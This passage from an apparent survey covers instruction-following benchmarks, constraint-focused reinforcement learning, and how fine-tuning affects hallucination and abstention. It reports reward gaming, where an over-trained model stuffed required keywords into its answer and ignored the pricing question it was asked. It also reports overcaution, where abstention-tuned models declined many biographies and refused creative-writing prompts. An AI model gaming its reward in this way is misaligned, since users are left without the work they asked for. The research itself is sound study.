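Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to test models on 58 new constraint types, using 300 prompts. They wrote some of the constraints themselves, collected others from language model users, and kept those that a program could check. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question, and another requires it to use every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The requests in the prompts came from unreleased WildChat conversations, and annotators confirmed that each constraint made sense with its request.

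GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. OpenAI's o3 was an exception among the leading models of the time.

Part of the drop from IFEval must come from difficulty, because the researchers deliberately included challenging constraints. Keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions would be harder than avoiding commas even for a model that had practised neither. Another of their experiments better separates the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity. They trained a model on IFEval's constraint types with different numbers, so that it practised limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the test's own ranges. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better.

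### Training on constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues tested published checkpoints of the open model Tülu 3 8B from different stages of training. They then trained the preference-tuned checkpoint further, using reinforcement learning to teach it to follow constraints. For the training prompts, they took requests from Tülu 3's supervised data and added constraints from IFEval's list and from 29 new types, none of which appear in IFBench. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and a program rewarded each response for the constraints it met.

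| Tülu 3 8B after | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| Preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| The original RLVR (the released model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| Preference training, then constraint-focused RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

The last model had trained on all of IFEval's constraint types, so only the IFBench column measures unfamiliar constraints. Its IFBench score rose by 19 points, so the skill carries over considerably to new constraints. On constraints about individual words, the score rose from 7% to 48%. But the gap between its IFEval and IFBench scores was still 48 points after this training, down from 56.

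More varied training prompts helped here too. The model did better on both tests when the prompts carried up to five or six constraints at once, although IFEval never combines more than three and IFBench never more than two. When whole categories of constraint were left out of training, the IFEval score suffered most without length or keyword constraints and hardly changed without those on capital letters or format. The score fell mostly where the model still had room to improve, since before training it already met 94% of the format constraints but only 69% of the length constraints. The small effect of leaving out format constraints is therefore weak evidence of transfer from the remaining categories.

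The choice of algorithm mattered more for familiar constraints than for new ones. Starting from the supervised checkpoint and using the same prompts, RLVR reached 85.8 on IFEval and preference training reached 76.9. On IFBench, which tests new constraints, the scores were 28.6 and 25.2.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, measure more cleanly how training on one set of constraints affects performance on another. They changed single constraints in 433 IFEval prompts, for instance by loosening a constraint so that every response that met the old version also met the new one. They then used preference training to teach the model to distinguish responses that met a constraint from those that met only the altered version. They tested the model on the other 108 IFEval prompts and on IFBench.

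| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.2 | 90.7 | 26.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.6 | 88.0 | 22.5 | 36.4 |

Llama gained more points on IFBench than on IFEval, but this is weak evidence against overfitting because it had much less room to improve on IFEval. Training eliminated a larger share of both models' failures on the familiar constraints than on the unfamiliar ones: 68% against 7% for Qwen, and 38% against 18% for Llama.

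### Constraints at the expense of the task

Constraint-focused RLVR also lowered Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 21.3%. The reward depended only on the constraints, so the model learned to satisfy them at the expense of the rest of the prompt. One training prompt required an answer of at least 972 words, with certain keywords and highlighted passages, on how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. An over-trained model repeated the highlighted words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" and never mentioned the price of flowers.

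Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered its request, without showing it the constraints. The ratings were lower after the training. Some loss is unavoidable when a constraint is severe, such as requiring every word of a summary to start with the next letter of the alphabet. But the fall on AlpacaEval, whose everyday requests mostly carry no such constraints, means that the model got worse at answering in general.

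As a remedy, the researchers added a reward model's score S for overall quality to the program's reward V:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose meeting the constraint earns V = 1. A good response that meets it then gets 2, keyword filler gets 0.5, and a good response that misses it gets 0, so filler is no longer the best option. With this reward, AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6 and IFEval stayed fairly high at 86.1, but IFBench dropped to 30, retaining less than a quarter of the original gain on unfamiliar constraints. The run stopped at 1,100 steps, while a typical run lasts about 2,000, so longer training might have recovered more.

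### IFBench scores in 2026

Scores have since risen a great deal. In June, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped IFBench from its Intelligence Index because the test no longer separated the leading models well enough. The firm still runs IFBench on new releases, with five attempts at each of 294 prompts (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). In late November, the top three models on its *IFBench Benchmark* page were Grok 4.3 with 83.3%, and Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each.

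Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are not among the three. The original Claude Fable 5 ranked first in the Index in June, when IFBench still counted towards it (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so its IFBench score cannot have been above 83%. General ability and exact constraint following are evidently not closely related at this level.

The best models have closed roughly three quarters of the gap between 50% on IFBench, which most leading models failed to reach in mid-2025, and GPT-5's 95.9% on IFEval, taken here as a realistic ceiling. The comparison is loose because the two groups may not have run the test in exactly the same way. IFBench also has the same weakness as IFEval, since its 58 constraints and their checking programs have been public since 2025, together with 29 similar types made for training, and developers have had more than a year to practise. An 83% on IFBench today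 is therefore weaker evidence of how well a model follows new constraints than the same score would have been when the test came out.

### Many instructions at once

IFBench gives a model one or two constraints, whereas a company's system prompt may contain dozens. The effect of adding instructions is hard to measure, partly because instructions differ in nature and can interfere with one another. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this by using only one kind of instruction. The model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. In an invented example, the rules turn "stone" into "cloud" and "lamp" into "river", so "stone lamp paper stone" should become "cloud river paper cloud". Each word that needs replacing counts as one trial, which a program can check against the correct replacement.

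GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was tested on 2,958 such requests with 642,430 trials. It could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. A 95% standard is lenient for a user who needs all the rules obeyed, because if errors were independent, a text that used each of 38 rules once would be entirely right only 14% of the time.

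These numbers describe one old model on an artificial task, but tests with more natural instructions show the same decline. In IFScale, a 2025 test from the company Distyl AI, models write a business report that must include up to 500 given keywords. According to Kutomanov, the best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the keywords when given all 500. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly flawless up to a certain number of keywords and then deteriorated quickly, GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. The most common error was leaving a keyword out. In another study that Kutomanov describes, Eliav gave five models between 10 and 160 rules to follow. With 80 rules, almost every response broke at least one, regardless of how the rules were formatted or where they were in the prompt.

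Two other results in the same review help explain the decline. In a test called MMMT-IF, requirements accumulated over a conversation of up to 20 turns, and repeating them all at the end raised compliance by 22 points. The models could meet many of these requirements but missed them when they appeared only earlier in the conversation. In 2026, Mittal combined IFEval's constraints with increasingly difficult tasks. Compliance fell by between 2% and 21%, and in one model the added constraints cut accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 27%. So constraints and tasks can interfere with each other even in models that have not had Pyatkin and colleagues' special training.

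### Standing instructions for coding agents

Programmers who use AI agents usually put their conventions in a configuration file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how reliably Anthropic's Claude Code follows one trivial convention, which is to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the instruction, the agent wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions. The experiment's 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 16,050 functions.

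McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the instruction from top to bottom, split the material over several files, and in some sessions added a second file that prohibited comments of this kind. None of these changes made a detectable difference. The statistical evidence favours no effect for length and contradiction, but is inconclusive for position and splitting. This seems to conflict with the results on many simultaneous instructions. A plausible explanation is that most lines of a long configuration file do not affect how a function starts, so they add text without adding rules that the agent must apply at the same time.

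Compliance did fall within a session, with the odds dropping by about 5.6% for each further function the agent wrote. At that pace, a hypothetical compliance rate of 90% would fall to about 83% after ten more functions. The actual decline was less regular, with much of it in the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not set out to test it. Compliance depended more on the task than on anything he varied on purpose, differing by 26 points between rebuilding a sidebar and writing a new analytics page.

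An annotation is about the easiest instruction one can give. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, studied fuller sets of directions, called skills, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of work. They collected about 500 public skills, had agents generate about 1,000 tasks from them, and tested 19 combinations of agent and model. In one task, the agent must repair a script that uses an outdated command-line program, and the skill requires the current program and a particular way to log in. A judge model scored each solution against a hidden list of such requirements.

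Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0 out of 100 for following the skills, and the open-weight GLM 5.1 scored 85.0. Four other models, including Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored about 57 to 60. The researchers work for Tessl, a company that runs a registry of skills. The scores also depend on the judge, and judges can be lenient. In a study by Harada and colleagues, which Kutomanov cites, a judge model rated 66% of responses as meeting all ten constraints, while a program counted only 21%. The differences between models are therefore better evidence than the absolute scores.

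### Reversing a familiar task

Skills often require something other than the model's default behavior, but rarely the exact opposite. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) tested reversed tasks. They told Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, and return twice the answer to arithmetic problems. Each model also did the tasks in the normal way, which is the kind of check that Choi's study of rewording lacked.

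Their measure, the Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR), counts only the items that a model can solve:

$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\text{rev}} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\text{std}} = y)$$

Here y is the normal correct answer, ŷ^std is the model's answer under the standard instruction, and ŷ^rev is its answer under the reversed one. In an invented example with ten multiple-choice questions, the model picks the right option on eight when asked for it. When asked for a wrong option, it still picks the right one on six of those eight, and on one of the other two. The IFFR is 6/8, or 75%.

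The table gives the rate, in per cent, for four of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction. The second column shows how often the model chose the right option on the reading test when it was supposed to.

| Parameters | Reading test, normal accuracy | Reading test | Science questions | Financial sentiment | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70.2 | 95.7 | 79.8 | 97.7 | 60.7 |
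| 2 billion | 81.1 | 98.0 | 92.1 | 94.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 90.6 | 80.7 | 36.1 | 32.5 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 92.8 | 25.1 | 20.1 | 57.3 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 95.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 17.7 |

The smallest model almost always chose the right option on the reading test, whether or not the prompt asked for it. Judged by accuracy alone, it would have looked fairly competent. The largest model followed the reversed instruction nearly every time. The 9-billion-parameter model's 25% failure rate is harder to interpret, because guessing among four options would give the same rate.

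The results for mid-sized models depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. On financial sentiment, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, which means the best and worst wordings were more than 80 points apart. The model could reverse its answers, but with some wordings it rarely did.

The arithmetic results need more caution. Only the undoubled answer counts as a failure, so a model can get a low failure rate by miscalculating. The two smallest models also solved so few of MultiArith's 180 problems, about 16 and 11, that their rates mean little. The largest model solved 97% of the problems but returned the undoubled answer in 17.7% of those cases, over three times the rate of the next smaller model. Farajidizaji and Raina explain this only as a return to the familiar task. They had switched off the models' reasoning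 and asked for the final answer alone, so the models could not write down the first result before doubling it. The failure might disappear with reasoning on.

In another test, Murthy and colleagues (2025) added instructions that change the answer to knowledge and multiple-choice questions. Farajidizaji and Raina report that even large tuned models failed to follow some simple instructions. They also mention a study by Góral and colleagues (2025), in which models picked an option when none was right.

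Webson and Pavlick found in 2022 that models fine-tuned on a few examples could learn about as quickly with irrelevant or misleading prompts as with sensible ones, which cast doubt on whether the models used the prompts' meaning. In the same year, Jang and colleagues tested negated prompts, such as ones that ask for an incorrect answer. Larger models did worse on these prompts, and the trend held for InstructGPT too. Among Qwen3.5 models, the larger ones mostly do better.

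### The stage responsible

Instruction tuning is only one possible cause of these failures. In the Sokoban experiments described earlier, supervised fine-tuning on unvarying prompts removed a model's ability to use new names for moves. Nobody has similarly compared a model's performance on reversed tasks before and after fine-tuning. All five sizes of Qwen3.5 went through the same post-training recipe, and the largest mostly followed the reversed instructions, so the recipe does not by itself prevent a model from reversing a task. A small model's tendency to give the right answer could equally come from pretraining, since questions on the web are usually followed by attempts at a correct answer. The studies of coding agents and of many simultaneous rules also tested only finished models.

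Tülu 3's scores come closer to isolating the effect of the supervised stage. It scored 20.7% on IFBench straight after instruction tuning, before any preference training. There is no baseline for this score, because Pyatkin and colleagues did not test the untuned model, which had no chat template. The neglect of the task in favour of the constraint, however, clearly comes from RLVR, since they measured the same model before and after it.

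They also tried leaving instruction tuning out. Three base models went straight from pretraining to constraint-focused RLVR, alongside post-trained models from the same families.

| Family | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from post-trained | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

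The base models ended slightly behind on the familiar constraints and ahead on the unfamiliar ones. Earlier post-training may have instilled habits in the other models that interfered with new constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues instead credit reasoning, because the base models were prompted to reason before answering and could produce much longer outputs. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations. It does show that a model can learn to meet new constraints without training on instruction-response pairs. The result is not necessarily a useful assistant, since the Qwen model trained from base won 1.1% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval.

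## Experiments on what instruction tuning does to factual knowledge

A response in the training data may state facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Suppose a question asks for the birthplace of the botanist Ilse Varn, an invented person, and the response is "Graz". A model with no information about Varn cannot infer the answer, but training still pushes it to give "Graz" a high probability. It could lower the loss by memorising the pair, or by becoming more likely to name a plausible town whenever a question asks for a birthplace. The second change would also make it more likely to guess the birthplaces of other people it learned nothing about in pretraining.

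Several researchers, including Gudibande and colleagues, therefore suspected that instruction tuning can teach models to hallucinate, that is, to make up plausible but false statements. Testing this requires first finding out which facts a model already knows.

### Known and unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) did this for Google's base model PaLM 2-S, with short questions built from the Wikidata database. They asked the model each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question.

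| Category | The model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures and tested it on questions about other facts, which it could answer only from what it had learned in pretraining. It learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model could reproduce most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had memorised the whole training set. The table gives test accuracy for training sets drawn from a single category.

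| Training examples | All questions, at the peak | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, at the peak | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Memorising unknown facts made the model fail on many questions it had reliably answered before. Across all the mixtures, a simple formula fitted the results well:

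$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

K is the fraction of the whole training set made up of known examples that the model has learned so far, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by about four points, and accuracy after training on such a set did fall from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of question that were absent from training, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model answer wrongly about who founded a company.

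The last column of the table is an extreme case, since few developers make 50 passes over their data. At the peak, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference, so stopping early avoids most of the damage. But a real instruction dataset mixes many tasks, and performance may not peak at the same time on all of them.

Training worked best on facts the model only maybe knew. It raised accuracy on other such facts to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it knew well. Both training sets had the same format, so the model had learned more than format. It had learned to recall facts it was unsure of more reliably. This result counts against the strictest versions of the superficial alignment hypothesis, but is consistent with its claim that the knowledge comes from pretraining.

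### A habit of guessing, or interference

Gekhman and colleagues attribute the spread of errors to unrelated questions to the model learning to answer without grounds. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares this explanation with two others. New facts might use up the model's capacity or overwrite old facts stored in a similar way.

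In one experiment, researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If the harm came from a general habit of guessing or a shortage of capacity, it should be equal in both cases. With a million facts, however, the name-like places reduced the model's accuracy on real facts it had known by 39 points, and the identifiers reduced it by at most 4. Names with one or two parts replaced by identifier fragments caused intermediate losses.

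A simplified model of memory explains why. Let k be the vector with which the network represents a place and u the vector for a country. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of country y as an answer for Milan by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u} \rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}} \rangle$$

where η is the learning rate and ū the average country vector under the model's current prediction. The first product is positive for Greece, so the step favours Greece as the answer. The second product measures how similar the two places look to the network, and decides how much of the push reaches Milan. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which kinds of name do more harm, and it gets that order right.

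The experiment is good evidence that interference causes forgetting, but it does not rule out the guessing habit. A model could learn to guess only on questions that resemble its training data, and a random identifier makes a question look very different. The test also covered only facts the model had known, while the worry about Ilse Varn is about what a model does when it doesn't know.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on four kinds of fact about invented people, such as their university. When every training example of one kind was unknown, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half, and the model paid less attention to the person's name in the question. This is plausible because the name does little to help predict an answer that never appeared with it in earlier training. Keeping some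 known facts of the same kind in the training data reduced the effect, and including a few known examples near the end of training reversed much of it.

The damage is smaller with real instruction data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. When they added a penalty for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier version of the model, accuracy ended at 85.2% instead, and a judge slightly preferred the answers. Training only the attention layers gave 86.0% accuracy but somewhat worse answers.

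### Wording borrowed from the training data

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* compares LoRA, which trains only a small correction to the weights, with training all the weights. The experiments mainly used Llama-2 models and datasets such as Alpaca, LIMA and Dolly. The researchers generated answers with each tuned model and then measured the probability the base model assigned to each token, as Lin and colleagues had done.

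After tuning with LoRA, the model differed from its base version mostly in the first 5% of each sentence, on words such as "However" and "typically". After full fine-tuning, it differed throughout the sentence and on all kinds of words. GPT-4 rated the LoRA model's answers as more factual than the fully fine-tuned model's. A model trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples beat one fully fine-tuned on 326,000.

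To find out where the errors came from, four experts marked phrases in the answers that were false or unhelpful. About 72% of these phrases occurred in the training data. The experts then read the training examples containing them and judged whether the model had taken each phrase from an example about a related concept. They thought it had for 87% of 1,000 phrases after full training and for 13.9% of 500 after LoRA.

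When asked who created the Superman cartoon character, a Llama-2-7B fully fine-tuned on Dolly named Jim Henson. Dolly contains the question "Who created Sesame Street?", with an answer that names Henson and two others. Both questions ask who created something, and the model seems to have carried Henson's name over from one to the other. The LoRA version correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, so the base model had the right answer available.

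When the annotators reworded the question to ask who was "credited with the inception" of Superman, the fully trained model named Chester Gould, who created Dick Tracy. The researchers counted this answer as correct, but it shows only that the new wording stopped the model from answering "Henson".

The study calls these links causal, which is too strong because they rest on judgments of resemblance. A reader can often find a related-looking example among 15,000. Retraining the model without the Sesame Street pair would be a better test. The contrast between the methods may also be exaggerated, because both used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. That is five times the rate OLMo 2's developers chose for supervised fine-tuning, whereas LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full training.

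Long training responses seem to cause another kind of error. Models trained on LIMA's detailed answers often began their own answers correctly and then padded them with invented details. After GPT-4 shortened LIMA's responses, a model trained on the shortened versions gave shallower but more factual answers.

### Examples that models fail to learn

Fine-tuning can also fail to teach what is in the data. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on their own training examples after the loss had stopped falling. They turned each example into a multiple-choice question with the original response as the right option, and had the model answer it five times. They counted an example as unlearned if all five answers were wrong. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3% of examples were unlearned.

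They traced the failures to five causes. The gains in the table are percentage points of accuracy on different benchmarks, so they are not directly comparable.

| Cause | Sign | Share of failures | Remedy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base model lacks the knowledge | It cannot answer before tuning | 18.7% | More pretraining, on documents about the missing facts | about 8 to 14 |
| The example contradicts the base model | It confidently prefers another answer | 13.2% | More pretraining, on verified sources | 1.6 to 2.8 |
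| Training examples contradict each other | Similar questions have different answers | 14.1% | Delete wrong examples, keep the other conflicting ones in separate batches | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| Later data displaces earlier data | Accuracy falls on datasets used early | 17.4% | Shuffle the data and repeat what the model is losing | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Too little training | Accuracy still rises with more passes | 14.6% | Train until validation results stop improving | 1.8 to 1.9 |

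The shares add up to 78%, which leaves about a fifth of the failures unexplained. The test also misses some examples where the model doesn't know the answer, because a model guessing among four options would get at least one of five attempts right about three quarters of the time. It mainly catches examples on which the model consistently prefers a wrong option.

Longer fine-tuning did little for missing knowledge. On medical questions, increasing fine-tuning from two passes to ten raised the share of learned examples from 65.3% to 66.8%, while additional pretraining raised it to 82.1%. The additional pretraining supplied about 20 documents for each missing entity, whereas an instruction dataset may mention a fact only once. But when Xue and colleagues applied this pretraining to OLMo 2 7B, results fell by 1.2% to 8.1% on all six general benchmarks they list. They suggest that the model was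 still adjusting, but ordinary forgetting would produce the same declines.

Xue and colleagues treat every example the model fails to learn as a shortcoming. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for facts the base model lacks, since the model performed best before it had learned them.

### Skills without new facts

Fine-tuning may still add something. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 OpenAssistant examples and, separately, on the far larger Tülu 3 mixture. They asked both models to describe 500 varied entities and 500 people, and a program checked each claim against web pages or Wikipedia.

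| Training data | IFEval | Coding | School mathematics | True claims, varied entities | True claims, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 57.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 76.6% | 36.0% |
| Tülu 3 | 71.7 | 89.3 | 80.7 | 79.1% | 34.4% |

The larger set made the model much better at following constraints and somewhat better at coding, but hardly more truthful. This is because thousands of examples can exercise the same skill, so practice on one helps with the next, while a fact such as a person's birthplace may appear only once, and learning it doesn't help the model with anyone else's.

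The findings are therefore compatible as long as "knowledge" means individual facts. *A Closer Look* also uses the word for skills, and in that sense its claim that instruction tuning adds no knowledge is too broad. Its experiments cover general-purpose datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that task-specific data may have different effects, as it did in Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

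### Learning to decline

If unknown facts teach a model to guess, one remedy is to train it to say "I don't know" instead. Gekhman and colleagues did this by replacing the answers to training questions the model didn't know. Before the change, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. Afterward, it answered 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right. Over all the questions, correct answers fell from 43% to 36%, but wrong ones fell from 57% to 22%. The change also prevented longer training from lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered.

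Becker and colleagues did something similar for long responses. They split each OpenAssistant response into claims and asked the base model five questions about every factual claim, twice each. If its answers did not consistently support a claim, a stronger model rewrote the response without that claim, or replaced the response with a refusal if too little remained. Tuning on the edited responses raised the share of true claims in the biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the tuned model declined to write 252 of the 500, up from 4, and the number of true claims halved. It also refused 30 of IFEval's 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

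Using the base model's own responses instead did not help. They contain only what the model can produce unaided, including its errors. Self-generated data therefore does not protect against made-up facts unless something checks it.

In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues varied only which factual claims they kept in the training data, and included 302 refusals in every version. The model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. The model trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims declined 13, and the one trained only on unknown claims declined 4. Although the versions also differed somewhat in the number of claims per response, this is the best evidence here for the guessing habit, because all three models were trained on the same number of refusals and the two trained on unknown claims rarely refused.

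Reinforcement learning can reward restraint directly. Under the usual scheme, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else 0, so a guess never does worse than "I don't know". Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, instead subtract a penalty λ for a wrong answer and give 0 for declining. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering pays on average when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{i.e. when} \quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

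With a penalty of λ = 1 for wrong answers, the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With λ = 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. In experiments on logic puzzles, higher penalties produced more cautious models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly rewards models for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

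The number of errors is not enough to evaluate training a model to abstain, because a model that always declines makes no errors. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) therefore divides test questions by whether the original model answered them correctly. The trained model should still answer the questions the original got right and decline the rest.

### Larger datasets and later training

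Most of these experiments used models with under 15 billion parameters, and many used datasets of only short factual questions. They show that training a model on facts it did not learn in pretraining can do harm, but not how many of a current frontier model's errors come from supervised fine-tuning. Developers have responded to the problem. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta matched Llama 3's instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining.

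Reinforcement learning does not necessarily stop models from guessing. Mohamadi and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models almost never declined to answer, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties for errors. The effect of the later training stages is easiest to see in Olmo 3 7B, which Becker and colleagues tested after each stage.

| Olmo 3 7B after | Biographies declined (of 500) | True claims, biographies | True claims, varied entities |
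|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Preference training | 200 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| RLVR | 229 | 51.8% | 78.5% |

The model became much more reliable on biographies as it learned to decline to answer. The share of true claims barely changed on the varied entities, where even the final version declined only 29 of 500. The later stages seem to have taught the model when to decline without much changing what it knows.
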